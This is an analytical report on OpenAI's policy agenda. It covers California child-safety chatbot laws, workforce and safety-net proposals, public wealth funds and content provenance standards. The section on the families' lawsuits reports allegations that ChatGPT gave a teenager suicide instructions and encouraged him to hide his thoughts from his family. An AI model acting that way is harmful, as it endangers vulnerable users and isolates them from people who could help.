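OpenAI's last request under youth safety concerns people who use AI to abuse children. Many laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) were written when making an image required photographing a child. OpenAI asks lawmakers to make sure these laws clearly cover images that AI has generated or altered, and to clarify the liability of people who intentionally try to produce or solicit such images. People could then be liable even if their attempt failed because the model refused.

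The agenda also supports standards that would make each report to the CyberTipline more useful. Companies use the CyberTipline to alert the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to suspected abuse. Investigators have to work through every report, so more reports are not necessarily better.

These requests follow a separate plan that OpenAI released in April with feedback from a group of state attorneys general, the center and the child safety organization Thorn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). They are the least controversial part of the youth agenda and put most of the legal risk on criminals. OpenAI writes that companies "should implement" detection, refusals, human oversight and monitoring, but does not say what should happen to a company whose safeguards are poor. *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint*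 (2026) objected that the April plan left out many kinds of harm, and in it Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the plan "half-measures."

### The veto and the rival ballot measures

California's lawmakers had tried a stricter approach in 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit interactions with them. The word "capable" made the bill strict, because a chatbot that behaves well in nearly every conversation is still capable of behaving badly in one. A cautious company might therefore have had to exclude minors completely. Supporters could reply that a product with this defect should not be sold to children.

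Lobbyists for OpenAI and large technology industry groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He signed a narrower bill, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Within a day of the veto, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, which made reliable age checks more urgent. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), accused the company of putting usage ahead of safety.

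Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure. In California, supporters of a proposed law can put it on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. The group's measure included bans on some chatbot behavior and a right for harmed minors to sue, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In December, OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely repeated SB 243. CalMatters reports that under the terms of both measures, the one with more yes votes would win, and that critics saw OpenAI's as an attempt to block stronger rules.

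On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They dropped the ban on chatbots capable of sexual talk with minors, the right to sue over the new duties, and an unrelated ban on smartphones in schools.

### Why Common Sense Media agreed and others refused

James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, gave practical reasons for the deal in the group's announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026). He said that competing measures would confuse voters and that children needed protection now, before AI repeated the harm done by social media. He called the result the strongest measure of its kind in the country. He was also willing to use any political tool that would get him most of what he wanted, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. His choice was reasonable, given the earlier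 veto and the prospect of a rich opponent. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the measure, money it might otherwise have spent fighting him.

Other advocates thought he had conceded too much. On February 4, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), representing eight organizations, sent lawmakers a letter with eight objections. The most serious was to the definition of harm. The measure required companies to look only for risks of "severe harm", which it limited to significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. If a chatbot drove a child into a deep depression without physical injury, that would not have counted as severe harm.

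They also objected that only the state's attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. Later changes would need a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers and would have to further the measure's purposes. John Bennett told KQED that the state could not simply fix the law in a year or two when new dangers appeared. He was also troubled that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that had worked with him on earlier bills.

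The full text of Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which the law firm filed with the attorney general, supports these main objections but not every detail of the letter. The measure required the company to warn parents when there was a "material risk" that a child would suffer severe harm, whereas Bennett and colleagues wrote that the company would have to be certain of it. They also wrote that the public could not see the audit reports, which is true of the complete reports, but the measure provided for published summaries. The exemption for business software, which they feared might cover ChatGPT, applied only to systems that only businesses use.

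The letter's claim about lawsuits was better supported. The measure preserved a child's right to seek damages under other state laws, but only when "acting in an individual capacity" and not as part of a class action, in which many people sue together. It did not expressly abolish class actions, but a company could have cited this wording to argue that it ruled them out, and individual lawsuits against a company of OpenAI's size are expensive.

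### From the ballot to the legislature

OpenAI and Common Sense Media soon stopped pursuing the ballot measure. On February 12, Fairplay (2026) and Encode welcomed the decision and promised to oppose any bill that copied it. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative fully. They argued that the measure protected OpenAI and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules. This objection would apply even to a well-written measure, because although a company knows its own product best, it also knows which duties it can easily meet.

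The campaign continued as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy proposals. Neither its emails nor the marketing on its website mentioned OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI had provided all of the coalition's funding, as Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* recounts. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two organizations withdrew their support. Golin had refused to join after he discovered OpenAI's role. He wanted advocates, parents and public health professionals to decide the rules.

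Two months after these reports, OpenAI wrote in the agenda that it was "proud to support" the coalition's efforts. Readers could not tell from this phrase that the company had been paying for those efforts. The coalition's requests may have been sensible, but the groups it approached lent it their reputations and had a right to know whose campaign they were joining.

Lawmakers meanwhile took up the subject themselves. SB 1119 was meant to build on the framework of the abandoned initiative, according to the July analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Steyer's deal with OpenAI therefore helped produce a law, though one quite different from what they had agreed on. Some groups that had criticized the initiative supported the bill, while others wanted it stronger. Business associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed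 it unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive.

The bill became weaker in several ways over the summer. The July version required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of finding a substantial risk and to undergo an audit every year. It also allowed punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond compensating the victim. The final law contains none of these provisions. Altman reportedly tried to lobby Newsom before the vote, but Gizmodo said it was unclear whether he played any part in the changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

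OpenAI endorsed the bill three days before the legislature passed it, in a letter to Governor Newsom dated August 28, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The letter lists seven provisions that the company supports, from age checks to limits on advertising. It doesn't list the right to sue, although OpenAI asked the governor to sign the whole bill.

### Three versions compared

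| | OpenAI's agenda | Ballot measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Minors who use AI; no legal definition of the companies or products | Users under 18 of chatbots for the general public, with exceptions such as voice assistants and narrow tools | Users under 18 of companion chatbots, defined as those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Audits | Independent, with common standards; no schedule | Every year, once the attorney general had written the rules | By January 1, 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years; companies with under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 |
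| Enforcement | Government oversight; no penalties named | Attorney general only; up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Can families sue? | Not mentioned | Not over the new duties; individual suits under other laws still possible | Yes, for actual harm from violations of the main safeguards |

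The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company sells it, so it can include general assistants. OpenAI clearly expects the law to apply to ChatGPT, since its letter discusses the bill's effect on ChatGPT for teenagers.

The ballot measure was stricter than SB 1119 on audits. It required them every year and directed the attorney general to make auditors test a chatbot's actual answers through controlled accounts. Under SB 1119, the auditor reports on the company's policies, practices and tests but doesn't have to test the chatbot. Under both the measure and SB 1119, the full report stays confidential and the public gets a summary. A separate law, AB 1405, governs the auditors. The agenda calls for common standards so that one audit could satisfy several jurisdictions, and the international youth safety institute that OpenAI proposed in June could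 share research and guidance to support this.

SB 1119 is much stronger on enforcement. If a company negligently failed to provide one safeguard to 10,000 children, prosecutors could seek up to $50 million. Families can sue for damages and legal costs if a child suffers actual harm because a company violated the rules on crises, default settings, disclosure or harmful conversations. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family cannot sue merely because a company skipped its audit. According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, no other AI or privacy bill from that legislative session created such a right to sue.

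The law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the reminders every three hours, but doesn't delay the deletion until the new protections begin. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the old duties would end on January 1, 2027, while most of the new protections begin on July 1. Unless lawmakers fix this, children will have fewer legal protections during those six months than they have now. OpenAI and other companies could close the gap by following the new rules early.

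### The families' lawsuits

The legislature named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. A letter by Padilla, published by the California State Senate (2025), summarizes their complaint. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam instructions, treated his suicidal thoughts as legitimate and encouraged him to hide them from his family, while presenting itself as the only one who could understand him.

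OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A chatbot can refer a boy to a crisis line and still encourage him to keep his plans secret, so the referrals would not settle whether OpenAI was responsible, even if that count is right. SB 1119 would require a company both to offer the referral and to take reasonable measures against harmful replies.

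According to the letter that EPIC signed, at least seven families had sued OpenAI by March 2026 over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations that the families linked to ChatGPT. Each family would have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide or hospitalization. The letter also cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT has harmed or helped.

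Outside court, OpenAI responded mainly by changing its product. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January and ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, ten days before it endorsed SB 1119. These changes may prevent some future harm but do not compensate anyone for past harm. The agenda does not discuss compensation, although OpenAI was already a defendant in these cases when it published the page.

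The Raines' case depends on older laws, which SB 1119 leaves in place. SB 1119 will not give them a new claim, because its safeguards do not apply until July 2027. But it may make later cases easier to prove, because a company that learns a child has died or engaged in serious self-harm will have to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form that others can use.

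## What does it offer workers, students and teachers?

The agenda offers workers training and easier access to AI now, and a stronger safety net later. It also supports investment in teaching and technology in schools. OpenAI gives no budget or timetable for any of this.

### Training for workers

The immediate proposals are fairly conventional. OpenAI supports investment in job training, and wants small businesses to get AI tools, technical support and hands-on lessons. It also wants regional AI hubs that connect employers and unions with colleges and workforce boards, the local bodies that oversee public job training. Through a hub, a hospital could tell a nearby community college that it needs billing clerks who can check an AI system's work, and the college could design a course to train them.

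According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Launch AI-Powered Jobs Platform in 2026*, OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 through its own training program, and it planned a jobs platform for mid-2026 to match people with these skills to employers.

There is little good evidence that such training works, and the figures OpenAI cites mostly don't measure its effects. In testimony to the House education and workforce committee, OpenAI's Chaya Nayak said that workers with AI skills can earn up to 50% more. But people with AI skills may also be better educated or work in richer industries, so the figure doesn't show how much a course would raise a warehouse clerk's pay. Nayak also cited OpenAI research which found that people with the right tools and training could do up to 56% of their work tasks much faster without losing quality. An employer could respond to the time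 saved by raising pay, assigning more work or cutting staff. A better test would compare the later wages of people who took a course with those of similar people who did not.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is more cautious about training than the company is. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* says that the evidence for traditional retraining programs is mixed and that workers will probably need broader help, such as easier access to unemployment insurance. The foundation wants to judge programs by whether people end up with better work and more stability. By that standard, issuing 10 million certificates would not in itself be a success. In May, the foundation committed an initial $250 million for research, support for displaced workers and new ways of sharing AI's gains, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers*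 (2026).

OpenAI also publishes data on how people use its tools at work. Its October 2025 workforce blueprint described this use as "more ask than task", meaning that people mostly wanted help with decisions and routine chores (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also reported there that its best models already matched or beat human professionals on about half the tasks in GDPval, a test of economically valuable work such as writing a legal brief. Employers could therefore give AI much more work than the usage data suggested.

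Usage data also can't show how many people have lost their jobs, because OpenAI doesn't see its customers' payrolls. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require the Labor Department to publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining tied to AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). The agenda supports "workforce transparency measures" but does not mention this bill.

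### The building trades agreement

OpenAI's best-known union partner outside education is North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members. In March, NABTU (2026) announced that it would work with OpenAI to expand apprenticeships and that OpenAI would support TradesFutures, a nonprofit that prepares people for them. GBCA, a contractors' association, says OpenAI is investing $1.5 million. The unions and their contractors spend over $2.5 billion a year on training, so this investment equals less than 0.1% of one year's spending.

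The agreement also serves OpenAI, which estimates that the country needs about 20% more skilled tradespeople than it has for the company to meet its 2030 computing goals. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) also stresses how much the company depends on construction workers. That makes the building trades an unusual test of its relations with labor, since electricians gain work from AI even if it replaces clerks and translators. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders who have embraced AI face resistance from their members.

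### Schools and teachers

The agenda says educators should "set the pace for how AI is adopted in schools". It also supports protected time for teachers to learn about AI, strong teaching in ordinary subjects such as history and math, and wider access to AI tools in schools and libraries. These are sensible aims, but OpenAI proposes no procedure for letting educators set the pace. School districts usually choose the software, and the agenda does not say whether teachers could refuse or delay a product their district had bought.

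OpenAI's main project with teachers began before the agenda, in July 2025, when it joined the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, to launch the National Academy for AI Instruction. The academy is meant to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten in the United States, through workshops and online courses. According to OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025), the company is contributing $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help and computing over five years. That is $25 per teacher, but Microsoft, Anthropic and New York City's teachers' union also support the academy.

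The academy gives unions some control over the training, which fits the idea that teachers should lead. It also gives OpenAI a way to win customers, because course developers get priority access to its technology and credits for using it. Teachers who learn with one company's tools may well keep using them. Two competitors are also involved, which reduces this risk, but all three companies would gain if schools used more AI.

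To support the academy, OpenAI cites a Gallup survey in which six in ten educators said they used AI tools and reported saving an average of six hours a week. That would greatly help an overworked teacher, but teachers estimated the savings themselves, and the figure doesn't measure whether their students learned more. Researchers could test that by giving an AI tutor to randomly chosen classes and later testing every class without it. The test has to exclude the tutor because students may hand in better homework with AI while learning less.

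The agenda calls for more research on learning, student wellbeing and fairness, and for developers to use the results. But it does not propose delaying wider access to AI tools until those results are in, so schools could buy the tools years before anyone knows which ones help.

### The April paper

For the longer term, the agenda refers to a much more ambitious program, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper first published on April 6 that contains ideas for an economy with superintelligence. OpenAI compares these ideas to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when the United States responded to industrialization with labor protections, safety standards and social insurance. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper warns that the gains from AI could end up with a small number of firms "like OpenAI".

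The agenda takes four ideas from the paper: portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets. It leaves out two others that would change working life more directly. In April, OpenAI wanted employers and unions to test a 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if productivity held up. It also wanted employees to have a formal role in deciding how their workplace uses AI.

Portable benefits are the simplest of the four. Many Americans get health insurance and retirement contributions through their employer, and can lose both when they leave a job. Under OpenAI's plan, contributions would go into a shared platform, and the benefits would follow the worker. If a designer worked three days a week for one firm and two for another, both firms could pay into the same account. Nicastro (2026), writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, dismisses much of the paper as old ideas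 that have failed, but he likes this one because benefits tied to an employer discourage people from changing jobs. Portable benefits would do less for people who can't find work, since they have no employer to pay in.

The tax proposals respond to Social Security's dependence on wages. American workers and employers together pay 12.4% of most wages into this public pension system. If a company replaces an employee who earns $60,000 with software, Social Security loses $7,440 a year, even if the company's profits rise. OpenAI suggests higher taxes on capital gains for the wealthiest, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labor. It would pair the increases with incentives for firms that keep and retrain workers, similar to existing tax credits for research, according to CFO Dive.

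The capital gains tax would be the easiest to administer because the tax authority already knows when people sell shares at a profit. To tax AI-driven returns, the authority would have to decide how much of a supermarket's profit came from AI forecasts and how much from lower rents or better managers, and companies would have a strong incentive to understate AI's share.

### A safety net that switches itself on

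OpenAI first wants existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, to work properly. Extra help would then start automatically when measures of AI's effect on jobs or wages passed a limit set in advance. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* mentions cash, training and wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when someone takes a lower-paid job. The help would shrink as the labor market recovered, Quartz reports, and Congress would not have to pass a new law in each crisis. The United States already has a modest version of this, which extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high.

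Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress starts the extra help when unemployment reaches 6% and ends it when the rate falls below 5.5%. In January unemployment is 4.8%, so the extra help does not start. In June the rate reaches 6.2%, and it does. Dana, a bookkeeper who earned $1,200 a week, loses her job that month. Ordinary unemployment benefits would pay her $500 a week for 26 weeks, and the extra help adds another 26 weeks.

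Dana finds a job after 34 weeks, but it pays only $800 a week. The extension has given her an extra $4,000. Wage insurance now pays half the difference between her old and new wages, or $200 a week. Unemployment has fallen to 5.8%, but the program continues because the rate is still above 5.5%. If the program started and stopped at the same 6% rate, it could switch on and off every month as unemployment moved around that level. In the summer the rate falls to 5.4% and the program closes to new applicants. Congress would have to decide beforehand whether Dana keeps her $200 a week.

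The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. If AI eliminated a third of all bookkeeping jobs while other industries were hiring, national unemployment might stay at 4.8% and Dana would get nothing extra. A separate threshold for each occupation would help her, but officials would have to decide who counts as a bookkeeper. If the law covered only job losses caused by AI, they would also have to distinguish those from losses caused by an ordinary recession.

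Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* supports adaptive safety nets but warns against limiting help to particular industries, which OpenAI's paper partly does. The think tank compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program whose strict eligibility rules kept out many people who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Searchlight wants Congress to improve unemployment programs for everyone. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Marinescu proposes combining targeted and universal help. Workers displaced by AI would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and everyone would get a small cash payment financed by a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise that payment if jobs became scarce across the economy.

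Searchlight has the better argument on eligibility. Dana needs the same help whether her employer replaced her with AI or went bankrupt, and a broad program wouldn't make her prove which happened. It would also cost more, and OpenAI's summary of the idea gives no thresholds, payment levels or total cost.

### Who would pay for a public wealth fund?

A public wealth fund invests money on behalf of a country's citizens. OpenAI's version would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. It could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. The most important question is how to "seed" the fund, which the paper leaves for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain value pay an annual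 tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares. If a company issued new shares for this each year and the fund never sold any, the public would own half of the company after about 28 years.

Two more concrete proposals followed the agenda within a month. On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. Fortune (2026) gives the bill's sales threshold. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI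 wanted other AI labs to give up a similar stake.

| | Altman's share tax | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies would give | 2.5% of their value every year | 5% of their shares, once | 50% of their shares, once |
| Which companies | Those above a certain value | OpenAI, and other labs if they agree | AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales |
| OpenAI's payment at a value of $852 billion | $21.3 billion in the first year | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |

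How much citizens would receive depends largely on the size of the stake. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would pay every American a little over $1,000. If the same companies gave 5% of their shares instead of half, each person would get about $100 a year.

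Even $100 is uncertain. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends because they reinvest their money, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone. Share prices could also fall. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the paper, says the fund would in effect give every citizen a stake in a generative AI mutual fund and tie social programs to the industry's success. Also investing in firms outside AI would reduce that dependence, but a fund that held only shares donated by AI companies would be fully exposed to it.

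A government stake would also create a conflict of interest. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. CAISI would be testing a company whose setbacks cost the Treasury money, and competitors that had given up no shares might reasonably doubt CAISI's neutrality. Sanders wants a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to vote the fund's shares and block decisions that hurt the public. That is much stronger public control than OpenAI has proposed. A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

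President Trump has also liked the idea of AI companies giving shares to the government. Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, told Mueller in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake* that such schemes of Trump's never seem to materialize or benefit working people. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* gives her doubts some support. The White House wanted a sovereign wealth fund but found it needed Congress, so it began arranging stakes in individual companies instead. Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes these deals, counted 41, only 15 of which had fully closed. A similar deal could give the government part of OpenAI without creating any fund that pays citizens.

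### Marketing or a starting point?

Lehane argued in April that describing the coming upheaval without offering solutions was not good enough. He had discussed similar ideas with about two dozen senators in the preceding weeks, according to Business Standard. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations technology office, agreed that governments were behind. She said in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) that the paper deserved to be taken seriously but the conversation should not end with the company that started it.

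In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) describes OpenAI's paper as marketing in the form of policy. One section of the paper asks policymakers to help workers start companies by letting AI handle the overhead, which he says describes OpenAI's product and gives government no role. He also observes that OpenAI wants structured ways for the public to influence how AI behaves, which it could set up without a law. Much of his case concerns safety, especially OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047. That record is a reason to distrust the company's promises on regulation, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would support higher capital gains taxes.

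Nemitz calls the paper corporate reputation management, but his argument about its economics is stronger. The New Deal gave workers enforceable rights, including collective bargaining, minimum wages and limits on hours. OpenAI would leave the wealth fund to cooperation between companies and policymakers, and would only encourage employers to test a shorter week. German car workers have a 35-hour week because their unions negotiated binding agreements. Nemitz is less convincing when he calls the proposals largely non-binding overall, because nobody could opt out of the new taxes if Congress passed them.

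The bigger doubt is whether anyone will try to pass these proposals. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that the ideas were not wrong, but that she had heard all of them in the Senate in 2023 and 2024 and that the mechanisms to carry them out were missing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" and wanted the industry to lobby for such a program. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that the ideas would become politically viable only if AI caused enough disruption to rearrange existing coalitions.

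The June agenda supports the skeptics on this point. In the frontier safety section, OpenAI names three state laws that it wants others to follow, but in the workforce section it names no bill, tax rate or benefit level and commits only to working with policymakers.

### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI kept its promise to fund outside work on the ideas. More than 400 people and organizations responded to the April paper, and on August 17 the company announced grants to 14 projects. The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. They run for six months and will report in 2027.

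Several of them address gaps in the paper, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank on the right, and the Urban Institute, one on the left, are running a commission that will link signs of labor market disruption to prepared policy responses. That could supply the missing thresholds for an adaptive safety net. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that belong to the person, including a "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Tax Foundation will compare ways to replace lost tax revenue from wages, and the European Centre for International Political Economy will compare wealth funds with employee ownership and other models.

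OpenAI says it wants grantees to challenge its assumptions, and it chose organizations with quite different politics. One grant, for work on measuring recursive self-improvement, went to the Institute for Security and Technology, which published Khan's critical review of the federal blueprint. Still, OpenAI picked the projects, and groups that hope for another grant may hesitate to conclude that an idea mainly helps the company. If grantees published their methods and data, others could check their conclusions.

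### California's rules for employers

The agenda does not discuss what employers may do to their workers with AI. California's legislature passed several laws on that subject this year, which Newsom signed on September 30. Besides limiting automated firing, the laws ban employers from using biometric data, such as facial or voice measurements, to predict a worker's emotional state. They also require employers to give written notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

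Workers seem to want such rules. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% said a person should make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7% said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. The federation campaigns for these protections, so its survey is not neutral, but the wording of the questions alone is unlikely to explain majorities this large.

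The layoff notices could also provide some of the data that Warner and Hawley want, although employers may prefer to blame a reorganization or weak sales.

Lehane endorsed four other California bills in his September essay, but none of the worker bills. The worker bills regulate businesses that buy AI, many of which are OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's closest proposal was to give employees a formal role in workplace decisions about AI, which it supported in April but left out of the agenda in June.

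## What rules does it want for deepfakes and AI-made content?

OpenAI wants the law to require AI tools to put signals of origin into the audiovisual content they generate. It supports protection against harmful uses of a person's voice or likeness, with safeguards for parody, journalism and other free expression. It also wants to make it a crime to distribute synthetic intimate images without consent, and to give victims stronger remedies. For elections, it supports disclosure rules for some AI-generated political ads and campaign messages, and a ban on intentionally distributing AI-generated content to mislead voters.

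Lawmakers had already acted on much of this. When OpenAI published the agenda, sharing intimate deepfakes had been a federal crime for a year, and California had passed a provenance law in 2024. Some of the newer laws also cover social media platforms and the makers of "undressing" apps, but OpenAI proposes no rules for either.

### How a file carries its origin

The agenda names one technical standard, C2PA. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops it, includes camera makers, news organizations and technology companies, and OpenAI sits on its steering committee. Files that follow the standard carry a signed record called Content Credentials.

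Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded town hall and posts it online. The standard works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software generates the picture and writes a record of which tool made it and when.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes the image data, and adds it to the record.
3. OpenAI signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file as metadata (data about the file).
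4. When Maria uploads the picture, the platform checks the signature against OpenAI's public certificate. A valid signature means that OpenAI signed the record and nobody has altered it since.
5. The platform computes the hash again. If it matches the one in the record, the record belongs to this picture, and the platform can label it as AI-made.

If Maria first edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second signed record that refers to the first. These records don't show whether a picture is truthful, because a news photographer's camera can sign a photo of a staged scene.

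The record is easy to lose. Platforms usually re-encode uploads to save space, which changes the file's data. If the platform drops the metadata, no record remains to check, and if it copies the old record into the new file, the hash no longer matches. To preserve the record, the platform has to check it before re-encoding the file and then sign a new one. A screenshot also loses the record, because it saves only what is on the screen.

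An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. OpenAI uses SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that changes the pixels in tiny ways that people can't see but a detector can find. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company pairs the watermark with a second method because each makes up for a weakness of the other.

| | C2PA metadata | Invisible watermark |
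|---|---|---|
| Information | Maker, tool, time and edits | Little more than which company's AI made it |
| After re-encoding | Lost, unless the platform preserves or renews it | Often survives |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| Who can check it | Anyone with C2PA software | Anyone with access to the right detector |

Sources disagree on how often watermarks survive. OpenAI says they can withstand changes such as screenshots better than metadata, but gives no survival rates. *SB 1000* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the technology immature and says that screenshot tools, compression and Photoshop can remove a watermark relatively easily. The committee was describing watermarks in general, so some systems may do much better. The analysis also warns that someone could feed a real photo into an AI tool and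 get it back unchanged except for a watermark. A politician could then point to the watermark to dismiss the genuine photo as fake.

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. In October it extended its provenance work to text, but only in the EU. Its public checking tool looks for both signals but recognizes only content from OpenAI's products. When the tool finds neither signal, it gives no conclusion, which is sensible because a real photo and a fake from another company's AI would give the same result.

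### How often platforms label AI content

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether five platforms labeled AI-made content as they had all promised. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third.

For a second test in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 items with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of the items they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

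Platforms labeled OpenAI's content more often than average. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every item made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), so everything those three platforms missed came from Google's or Meta's tools. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service, although it also sits on C2PA's steering committee. This supports OpenAI's first request, because a legal duty on every AI company would give platforms more signals to read.

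But platforms also have to read them. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that AI had made it, and the notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025). C2PA points out that TikTok has labeled more than 3 billion pieces of content, but that total doesn't show how many it missed.

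### California's duties for AI companies and platforms

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and the time, and include a unique identifier. Companies must also offer a free tool for checking content.

The act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which became law by the end of September and took effect immediately, was written to remove that threshold. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's August summary, lists this among the bill's main changes. The California Legislature's *SB 1000* would also require the hidden disclosures to work with widely accepted industry standards, which is close to what OpenAI wants.

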